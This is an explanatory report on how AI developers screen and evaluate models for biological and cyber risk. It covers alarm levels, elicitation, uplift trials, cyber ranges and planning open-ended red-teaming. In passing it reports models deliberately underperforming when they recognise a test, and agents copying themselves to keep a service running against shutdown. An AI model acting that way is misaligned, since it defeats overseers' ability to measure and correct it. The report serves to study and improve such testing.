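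The elicitation gap is probably the hardest term to get right, because it differs so much from test to test. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b by 8.7 points on a broad knowledge test and by 43.4 points on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, but lowered it by 7.8 points on a test of practical tasks with tools. A gap measured on one test could therefore be far off for another, so developers should measure it on the screen itself, and again whenever elicitation techniques improve.

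For much the same reasons, the EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, under-elicitation, safeguards that fail and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but the Code gives no numbers for it. The Code also exempts the lighter tests at trigger points from its elicitation standards, so a screen that complies with it could still have a large elicitation gap.

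The margin must be wider still if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge such a model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it, and should set its alarms to go off earlier than those for a model kept on the company's own servers. In the formula, the elicitation gap would have to include fine-tuning by outsiders, and the growth term would have to cover years of better techniques. If those two terms came to 35 points instead of 18, the alarm level would drop to about 30.

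### What the screen's errors cost

Any alarm level trades missed dangers against unnecessary evaluations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer screens 20 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and that two are truly over the threshold. The screen raises an alarm for 95% of checkpoints that are over the threshold and clears 70% of the rest. On average, the results would be:

| | Over the threshold | Below it | Total |
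|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1.9 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The developer runs about seven intensive evaluations instead of 20. At four weeks each, that is about 29 weeks of testing instead of 80. About three in four alarms are false, which may frustrate the specialists but doesn't mean the screen is bad. The chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous checkpoints is more serious. If the errors are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10%.

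A lower alarm level would reduce the chance of a miss. Suppose it let the screen catch 99% of dangerous checkpoints but clear only half of the others. The chance of a miss would fall to about 2%, and the number of intensive evaluations would rise to 11. Each miss prevented would take about 46 extra evaluations. Whether they are worth running depends on what happens after a miss. If the model gets a full assessment before release anyway, the developer may find the problem a few weeks late. If staff are already using the model widely, or the developer is about to publish the weights, a miss could do enough harm to justify the 46 evaluations.

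Running the same screen twice probably helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because most of the reasons for a miss are likely to be the same in both runs. With independent errors, a dangerous checkpoint would escape both runs only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of missing at least one of two dangerous checkpoints would fall to 0.5%. But a model that refuses a question in the first run will probably refuse it again in the second, and a topic that the screen leaves out will be missing from both.

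Suppose four of the five percentage points of misses come from such lasting causes and one comes from chance. A second run would then remove almost all of the chance misses and none of the others. The risk of missing at least one dangerous checkpoint would fall only from nearly 10% to about 8%, and ten more runs would hardly change it. False alarms would also rise if each run could produce its own. The developer gains more from a second test that could fail for different reasons, such as one with new question formats, another grader or a helpful-only model.

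Errors can also be shared between checkpoints. Two checkpoints from the same training run probably refuse the same questions and have the same blind spots. If the screen always caught both or neither, the chance of missing at least one would be 5% instead of nearly 10%. But whenever the developer missed one, they would miss both, so the later screen could not make up for the earlier one.

### How screens fail

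A screen is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report, four models all scored 98.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but between 27.7% and 62.9% on harder problems from a programming olympiad. With a fixed alarm level, a saturated screen produces an alarm for every strong model. Comparing a new model with an earlier one can lead to the opposite and more dangerous error of missing a real improvement, because neither model could score any higher.

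The remedy is to write harder tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Shanghai report, added 17 complex scenarios to its test of autonomous hacking, for a total of 32 environments. The old alarm level no longer applies after such a change, so the developer has to run some earlier models on the new tasks to find where the threshold falls on the new scale.

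Signs of weak elicitation include scores that jump after a modest improvement in prompts or tools, and transcripts in which the model solves the problem but gives the answer in the wrong format, or its software crashes. Developers can fix such failures or at least count them. Some weaknesses are harder to see. Tse and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. A screen without fine-tuning could therefore give a low score to a model that still has the knowledge.

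Contamination means that the test questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data. The usual sign is a much higher score on published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Contamination mostly causes false alarms, which waste time but are otherwise harmless. It becomes dangerous when the developer judges new models against contaminated ones. A more capable successor may look no better than an earlier model if contamination inflated the earlier model's score. And if the developer bases the alarm level on contaminated models that were over the threshold, the level will be too high for an uncontaminated model.

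Refusals lower a score when the grader counts them as wrong answers. Suppose a model refuses 15% of the questions and gets 55% of the rest right. Its score is 0.85 × 55, or 46.75, just under the alarm level of 47. If the developer leaves out the refused questions, the score is 55 and the alarm goes off. This is better, but the score still omits what are probably the most relevant questions. Giving the whole screen to a helpful-only model solves the problem. A developer without one should report the refusal rate next to the score, and should be suspicious if scores in a dangerous area fall after safety training while general ability keeps rising. A model that underperforms on purpose, perhaps because it recognises the test, can produce the same pattern without any visible refusals.

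A screen's results don't reveal gaps in its coverage. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents copy themselves to keep a service running. In the original scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a success rate of 0% on one of the main measures. When the researchers added a process that kept shutting the service down, the rate rose to 70%. A screen with only the original scenario would have missed this, however often developers ran it. Developers learn about such gaps from intensive evaluations of models that the screen cleared, from open-ended red-teaming, or from incidents.

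### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Some of the most explicit uses of early-warning levels come from China. The "yellow line" proposed in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) worked, at that stage, much like an alarm level. It would show that a model was getting close to a "red line", which marks an extreme risk. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while models above it would need more rigorous checks and safety measures.

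In its 2025 report, Shanghai AI Laboratory used the two lines to sort 18 models into zones. Models in the green zone are fit for routine release with continuous monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. For those in the red zone, further development, release or both must stop until the risk is lower. The yellow line came to trigger safeguards as well as tests. This protects people during the deeper evaluation, but it also makes false alarms worse, because each one restricts a product.

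No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The result was least certain for biology and chemistry, where the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and in-depth assessment. Its tests also gave mixed results. It rated the models green for spotting errors in laboratory protocols, but midway between green and yellow for hazardous knowledge in biology and in chemistry.

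The February 2026 update by Liu and colleagues didn't settle the matter. It covered newer models in five areas, but not biology or chemistry. The researchers acknowledge that they may not have drawn out the models' full capabilities, and that in some areas they had to use benchmark scores as a proxy for real help to an attacker. They also concluded that the threat from advanced autonomous hacking was still low. By September, OpenAI had found that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capability. The two organisations tested different models against different standards, but a reassuring result in this area may be out of date within a few months.

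Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the latest edition of the underlying rules, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, in July 2026. In November, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI adapted its zones to models with published weights. Developers can fully release a green-zone model only if the risk would still be acceptable after someone removed its safeguards. In the yellow zone, they should stage the release or restrict access, and in the red zone they should suspend the release. The usual yellow-zone measures, such as checking users' identities and filtering requests, stop working once anyone can download the model, so the developer has to assess the risk before publishing the weights.

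Z.AI says it followed this order when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave the model to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### When every model sets off the alarm

Once a developer's models regularly score above the alarm level, the screen no longer helps decide which ones need an intensive evaluation. Raising the alarm level would make alarms rarer without making any model safer. A harder screen may help for a while if the old one was saturated. But if the models really are close to the threshold, the developer is left with either running the intensive evaluation every time or assuming that the threshold has been reached and applying the safeguards.

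Whether to run an intensive evaluation after an alarm or apply safeguards at once depends partly on how often the alarms are true. Suppose that an evaluation costs one unit and is always correct, and that safeguards on a model that doesn't need them cost five. In the example with 20 checkpoints, 74% of alarms were false, so each evaluation would save an average of 3.7 units in unnecessary safeguards. If 90% of alarms were true, it would save only half a unit, which is less than it costs. The developer would then do better to apply the safeguards at once, as OpenAI did for biology with ChatGPT agent. This is also safer when the evaluation might miss something.

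A developer that assumes a model has crossed the threshold does not learn how far past it the model is, a drawback that the calculation leaves out. The developer may then choose safeguards that are too weak, or fail to notice that the next threshold is close. It should keep the old screen's results as a record but build a new screen for the higher threshold, with its own alarm level.

The assumption is also much harder to accept at the highest thresholds. If the rules require a halt to development, treating the threshold as reached means stopping work, perhaps for months, because of a cheap test that is often wrong. The developer then has a strong reason to pay for an intensive evaluation, and an equally strong commercial reason to want it to show that the threshold has not been reached.

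## What intensive evaluations add, and how well screens predict them

Anthropic described an intensive evaluation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. The biology tests addressed two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one concerns novel weapons that could cause even greater harm.

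Part of the work was automated, but Anthropic put more effort into each score than it would for a screen. Its staff studied failed attempts and rewrote the prompts to prevent similar failures. They gave the model tools, usually let it reason at length, and set it long tasks such as designing a complete multi-step virology process. They tested several checkpoints and a helpful-only model, and reported the highest score.

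More than a dozen experts then tested the model at every stage from idea to release and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it offered insights that few experts could. Anthropic counted a median of 2 as a meaningful signal for the lower threshold. For the higher threshold, it looked for a 4 from at least a third of the experts. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

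Red-teaming and uplift trials take too long to repeat on every checkpoint, so Anthropic ran them on one helpful-only version made from an earlier checkpoint. It used the automated scores to argue that this version was about as capable as the released model, so applying the results to the released model still depended on those scores.

A helpful-only model can also perform worse than the released version. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic suspected that this version also had poorer judgement than the released one, which modestly reduced its confidence in the results. Poor judgement was one of Anthropic's main reasons for placing the model below the higher threshold, so the company may have underestimated the released model's judgement when it made that decision.

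Outside evaluators have expertise that a developer lacks and less reason to want a low score. The consultancy Deloitte ran a separate red-teaming panel for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic reported that the panel found the model more capable overall than Mythos Preview.

The time and money a trial takes depend mostly on whether participants work in a laboratory. In one of Anthropic's trials, 12 biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours each, or at most 192 hours in total. A trial by the research organisation Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions each, a maximum of almost 24,000 hours. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the Active Site trial, reports that it cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. A good set of biology questions can cost less or more than that to create. METR puts the Virology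 Capabilities Test (VCT) at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Unlike a trial, which needs new participants each time, a question set can be reused on a developer's next model. METR considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

### How much biology testing consisted of quizzes

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, examined the published biology tests of eight developers. About 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, which Ho and Berg defined as closed questions that a computer marks. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk. The percentages date from June 2025 and don't show how much each test influenced a decision.

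Ho and Berg thought some benchmarks were much better than others. Many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench tests whether models can find errors that its designers planted in public protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg considered the VCT the most informative. Its questions, which often include images, ask how to fix practical problems in virology experiments, and its designers tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet.

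Ho and Berg concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Models had already reached the top of most public benchmarks, and the other tests were hard to interpret because developers described them only briefly. In one uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for significant risk at five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and the system card didn't explain whether such a score was possible. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to switch on stronger safeguards for the model, because nobody could rule out the danger. To learn more, they suggested laboratory trials, perhaps every six months.

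### The same generation of models in a quiz, at a desk and in a laboratory

Studies of models from mid-2025 allow a rough comparison between capability screens and intensive evaluations. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

Models helped novices a great deal on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little biology experience. In one condition they could choose among leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and in the other they had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without,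 while experts using the internet had averaged about 22%.

Six of the eight task sets relied on the same ten people, who alternated between working with and without the models. Everyone also knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the published questions online. The effect is probably too large to come from these flaws alone, but its size is less certain than the interval suggests.

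From June to August 2025, Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged their samples without knowing who had used AI.

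Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more completions would have put the AI group ahead. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) was 0.74 to 2.62.

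The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

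The trial did show that very large effects are unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a five-fold effect in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The upper end of the interval for mid-2025 models is 2.62, well below a five-fold effect.

The ratio of 4.16 is for correct answers and the ratio of 1.42 is for finished experiments, and the participants differed, so the two can't be used to convert desk results into laboratory results. But both studies used much the same models, and the apparent benefit was smaller when the task was closer to real work. For novices in mid-2025, biology screens therefore tended to overstate the danger.

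### Why novices got less out of the models than the scores suggested

Some of the shortfall probably comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. A text answer can't easily show someone what healthy cells look like, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

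Bad advice also held participants back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the trial's cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work. The notebooks showed that 29 people in the AI group had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original coding had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which put the success rate at 21% and made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. People who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so the 41% might not hold for everyone. Still, many participants failed at a step that a better model could have got right on a computer.

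Novices also had trouble getting the best answers the models could produce. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

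Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well than 2026 models do. A screen made up of expert questions would miss that improvement, although it may matter more to a novice than a few more points on a virology test. Developers could add real questions from trial participants to their screens, including the vague and mistaken ones.

Some newer tests come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks on raw experimental data, because the tidy figures in scientific papers can hide how ambiguous everyday results are. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an outside test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model could carry out on its own. If automated equipment takes over more of the handling,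 a novice's lack of practical skill will be less of a safeguard, and tests like this should give earlier warning of that change than trials in which people do the lab work by hand.

### When the screen stays flat and the model improves

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report results from both screens and intensive evaluations for several models. Experts averaged 0.221 on the VCT, and any score at or above that level counted as notable.

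| Model | VCT | Two long virology tasks (notable above 0.80) | Human-run test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.79 and 0.91 | Protocol trial: 6.6 critical failures on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.57 | 0.81 and 0.94 | Protocol trial: 4.3 critical failures on average |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 and 0.91 | Team exercise: two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |
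| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.58 (revised version) | 0.81 and 0.87 | Team exercise: specialists slightly ahead |

The protocol trial also found less danger than the screen suggested. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a full procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Ten used Opus 4.6, 12 used Mythos Preview and six had only the internet. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Both models scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT, but neither group that used them averaged close to 1.8, and nobody wrote a complete procedure.

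Both tests ranked the two models in the same order, but results from groups this small can easily be misleading. In an earlier trial, users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than users of its successor. They had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours, which may or may not explain the difference.

With Mythos 5, the error went the other way. Its VCT score was almost the same as that of Mythos Preview, and it scored below the notable level on one long task, partly because its shorter answers skipped small steps that earned points on the rubric. Anthropic still judged that the model had made significant gains, based largely on tests with people. In one of these tests, six biologists each worked with someone skilled at using language models to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders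 estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic called this the strongest signal from any single evaluation for the higher threshold, although no team worked without AI for comparison and graders guessed how much time was saved. The generalists' success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if six equally good teams were ranked at random, generalists would take both top places one time in five. The model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage, or the specialists may have kept a modest advantage that six teams were too few to reveal. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did marginally better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

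This exercise may have found so much more than the novice trials did because of the pairing with a skilled user, which largely removed the problem of drawing out the model's ability. A determined group could also recruit such a person, so a developer that tests only novices working without one may underestimate what a team could achieve.

Small differences in scores on these benchmarks mean little. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated the software that runs the VCT. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic now describes its automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging chemical and biological risk in its most capable models.

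### Nobody has measured how often screens miss

Nearly all these comparisons involve models that did well on the screens. Developers have little reason to pay for a trial of a model with a low score, and Anthropic says it may leave out uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, since the results would probably not change its assessment. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it means researchers learn a lot about the screens' false alarms and hardly anything about their misses. Similarly, doctors who took biopsies only from patients with suspicious scans would not find out how many tumours the scans had missed.

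The claim that a low score is reassuring therefore rests mainly on reasoning. It is plausible for models far below expert level, but much less so for a model just short of an alarm level. Developers already running a trial could test the claim by including a weaker model that the screen had cleared. METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward, although a useful comparison would still need enough people in each group.

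### Hacking challenges, simulated networks and real software

Realistic tests are easier to build in cybersecurity, because a developer can simulate the target and a computer can check whether the attack worked. The less intensive tests are usually capture-the-flag challenges, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's exercise with the practice server. More intensive tests use a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines where the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack.

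The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step simulations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview took over one of the Institute's ranges completely in three out of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. In another set of end-to-end scenarios, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, even though it had essentially reached the top of two popular challenge-type benchmarks.

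A small gain in reliability on single steps can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model has one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the attack 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of four percentage points, while the success rate on the full attack more than doubled. Real agents can retry and find other routes, so their results won't match these numbers, but testing full attacks on a cyber range can reveal a jump that a set of short challenges would miss.

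In the spring of 2026, the challenges hid a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested a cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI later combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). According to Epoch AI, the earlier confusion arose because many of the benchmarks people first used were nearly saturated, and because some scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

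Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Finding the weakness is a separate skill, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for it. The evidence on that skill comes from real software. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use, so the companies may have found more mainly because they searched more.

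Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. Curl was an unusually hard test because it is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding weaknesses, as were earlier models, and that its main advantages may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses matter. A fairer comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget.

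Cybersecurity screens can therefore err in both directions. Saturated challenges understate how much a new model has improved on the last one. Screens can also overstate what a model would achieve against a real target. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, for example, switches off standard security protections and gives the model the location of the weakness. Even in defensive work, early users told Axios that results depended on how well people directed the models and checked their output. The gap between screen results and real-world performance is probably smaller than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out the attack itself, see that it has failed and try again.

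Ranges also don't stay difficult for long. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of the Institute's attack simulations. Once strong models routinely finish a range, it is useful at best as a screen.

### What an old trial can show about a new model

Even a well-run trial may be out of date by the time it is published. METR counted four new leading models launched during Active Site's trial. The last session was on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, when the newest model in the trial was six months old. Mythos Preview followed in April. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and users' skills keep improving.

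The reanalysis partly supports this warning, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back. That doesn't prove that a repeat of the trial would find a large effect, since participants would still have to do the laboratory work. The original trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, such as getting a laboratory and materials, but it gave people only eight weeks, and a determined attacker might keep trying for much longer.

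METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model between trials. If a trial later shows that a model is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, the developer can tighten its safeguards. METR acknowledges that this works only while the developer still controls the model.

A positive trial result stays useful for longer than a null one. If a trial shows that a model substantially helps novices, more capable successors will probably help them at least as much, so the developer can keep the safeguards on without repeating the trial. A trial that finds no significant effect is some evidence about equally capable or weaker models, within its margin of error, but it can't rule out that a stronger successor would help novices substantially. An unchanged benchmark score isn't enough to extend the null result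 to a new model, since Mythos 5 scored no higher than Mythos Preview on the VCT and still helped its users more.

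## Running open-ended red-teaming and following up what it finds

Developers can't specify the tasks for open-ended red-teaming in advance, but they can plan who takes part, which model and tools participants get, how participants keep records, and who follows up findings. Without this planning, weeks of exploration may produce little more than a collection of unusual transcripts.

### What the EU Code and other guidance ask for

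Measure 3.2 of the EU Code requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations. Samwald and colleagues put this measure in the part of the Code about analysing risks that a developer has already identified. A company could therefore comply by letting testers explore freely within biology or hacking, without asking them to look for risks that nobody has listed. When signatories draw up their list of risks, they must consider relevant information about the model, which would include anything red-teamers had found, but the Code doesn't require them to run red-teaming for that purpose.

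The Code sets no minimum hours and prescribes no method for open-ended testing, but its general standards for evaluations apply. The team needs technical skill, knowledge of the risk and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Its sample qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, describe experts, but they are only indicative, so a company can add lay testers to a qualified team.

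CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the incentive to sign the Code as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the AI Act. But the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, so regulators have had little time to settle how much open-ended testing is enough.

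The April 2025 version of METR's example framework, based on a draft of the Code, went further. It had a section on open-ended red-teaming, in which METR proposed bringing in people from civil society, academia, security research and affected communities, who would be free to look for new kinds of attack, unexpected failures and the limits of what the model can do. The framework's imaginary developer would then analyse the findings, add them to its risk assessment and use them to improve later evaluations. The August 2025 version, which follows the final Code, has no such section, although METR kept open-ended testing in the summary.

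The most practical guidance is in OpenAI's white paper on its work with outside testers, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). It divides a campaign into four steps: choosing the people, choosing the version of the model, preparing instructions and interfaces, and turning the results into evaluations. The paper also covers directed red-teaming, and its recommendations are advice rather than commitments.

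### Setting the brief

For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions to test the model as they choose. It also recommends pairing each area of testing with questions or hypotheses about who might be harmed, by whom and how. Hypotheses make findings easier to interpret, but they also make the testing less open-ended by steering testers towards dangers the company has already thought of. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally choose the first priorities, because they know the early test results, and that outside experts then refine or broaden those priorities.

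A developer can get some of both by giving testers information in stages. In the first sessions, testers might have only a description of the product and one broad question, such as "What can this model do that would surprise the people who built it?" Later, they would see the internal results and existing threat models, and could use the remaining time to explore whatever those documents leave out. The drawback is that several testers will probably start by rediscovering things the company already knows.

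The brief should also tell testers which systems the model may access, whether it may contact anyone outside the test, and whom to call if something goes wrong. If the model works as an agent, its instructions should include the same limits.

### Choosing the people

Domain experts can tell whether a surprising answer is correct and whether it matters. For example, OpenAI brought in scientists to examine how well its o1 models could develop biological protocols. But experts tend to explore their own field. They are also getting harder to find, because as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge how risky an answer is.

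Security researchers are used to making a system do something its designers didn't intend. They are most useful once a model has tools, because many surprises then come from combinations of permissions. But they may spend most of their time defeating safeguards unless their brief makes clear that finding a new capability counts as much as finding a jailbreak.

Lay users ask vague questions, misunderstand answers and use products for purposes nobody planned. In Active Site's laboratory trial, this kind of behaviour strongly affected how much help novices got from a model. Lay users often won't notice when a technical answer is dangerous, so an expert should read their transcripts too.

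Specialists in auditing AI models, by contrast, know that a model may treat a strange situation as a test, and that changing one detail in a prompt can reveal why it behaved as it did. They can find odd behaviour that has no obvious connection with biology or hacking, but may need help to judge what harm it could cause.

The right mix of testers depends on the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest varying testers' age, education, location and languages. Internal staff can start earlier and see confidential material. External testers reduce conflicts of interest but don't eliminate them, since early access to a model gives some of them a head start in research or business.

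How a company pays red-teamers affects what they look for. A bonus for each finding encourages quick and obvious ones. Hourly pay makes it easier to spend two days on a hunch that may come to nothing, as open-ended work often requires.

### Choosing the model, tools and time

OpenAI's guidance compares four stages at which outsiders might get access. A version without safeguards can reveal basic risks early and leaves the most room for discovery, but before post-training a model is hard to use and may not show its full ability. Versions with some or all of the safeguards are closer to the product. The released product is the most realistic, but customers already have it by then.

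For open-ended work on dangerous capabilities, the best choice is usually a late helpful-only model with the same tools as the planned product. Testers should also spend some hours with the product itself, because a few problems arise only when the model, its safeguards and its tools work together. The interface also matters. OpenAI has given testers API access for running many prompts, the consumer product for realistic use, and a platform that shows several answers side by side, which makes it easier to notice when a model does something alarming in only one answer out of five.

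Outside testers often get less than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only ask questions and read the outputs, which sometimes include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal activity, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. White-box access lets testers examine the model's internals fully and fine-tune it.

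Black-box access is enough to start exploring, especially if testers can see the model's reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Deeper access is more useful for explaining a finding. For example, a tester who can fine-tune the model can check whether an ability that shows up once in 50 attempts becomes reliable after a little training. Deeper access also creates a security risk, because fine-tuning rights or details of the safety filters would be valuable to an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with controlled interfaces, logging and legal agreements.

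Time is the most obvious shortage. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Five working days would be a quarter of the time given in the Code's example. A short deadline probably hurts open-ended red-teaming more than fixed benchmarks, because testers first need a few days to learn what is normal for a new model. Testers under pressure will also tend to repeat attacks that worked on the previous model.

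### Running and recording the sessions

OpenAI asks testers to record the prompts and answers, the type of problem, how serious they think it is, and how they reached that judgement. The company acknowledges that this format must change as models hold longer conversations and use more tools. For an agent, the record should include every tool call, the files it changed and its network traffic. The record should also identify the exact model version and settings, or the finding may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

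Testers should log unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a behaviour appeared in one attempt out of three or one out of 3,000. The unsuccessful attempts also show which areas testers explored, which matters a great deal if they find nothing.

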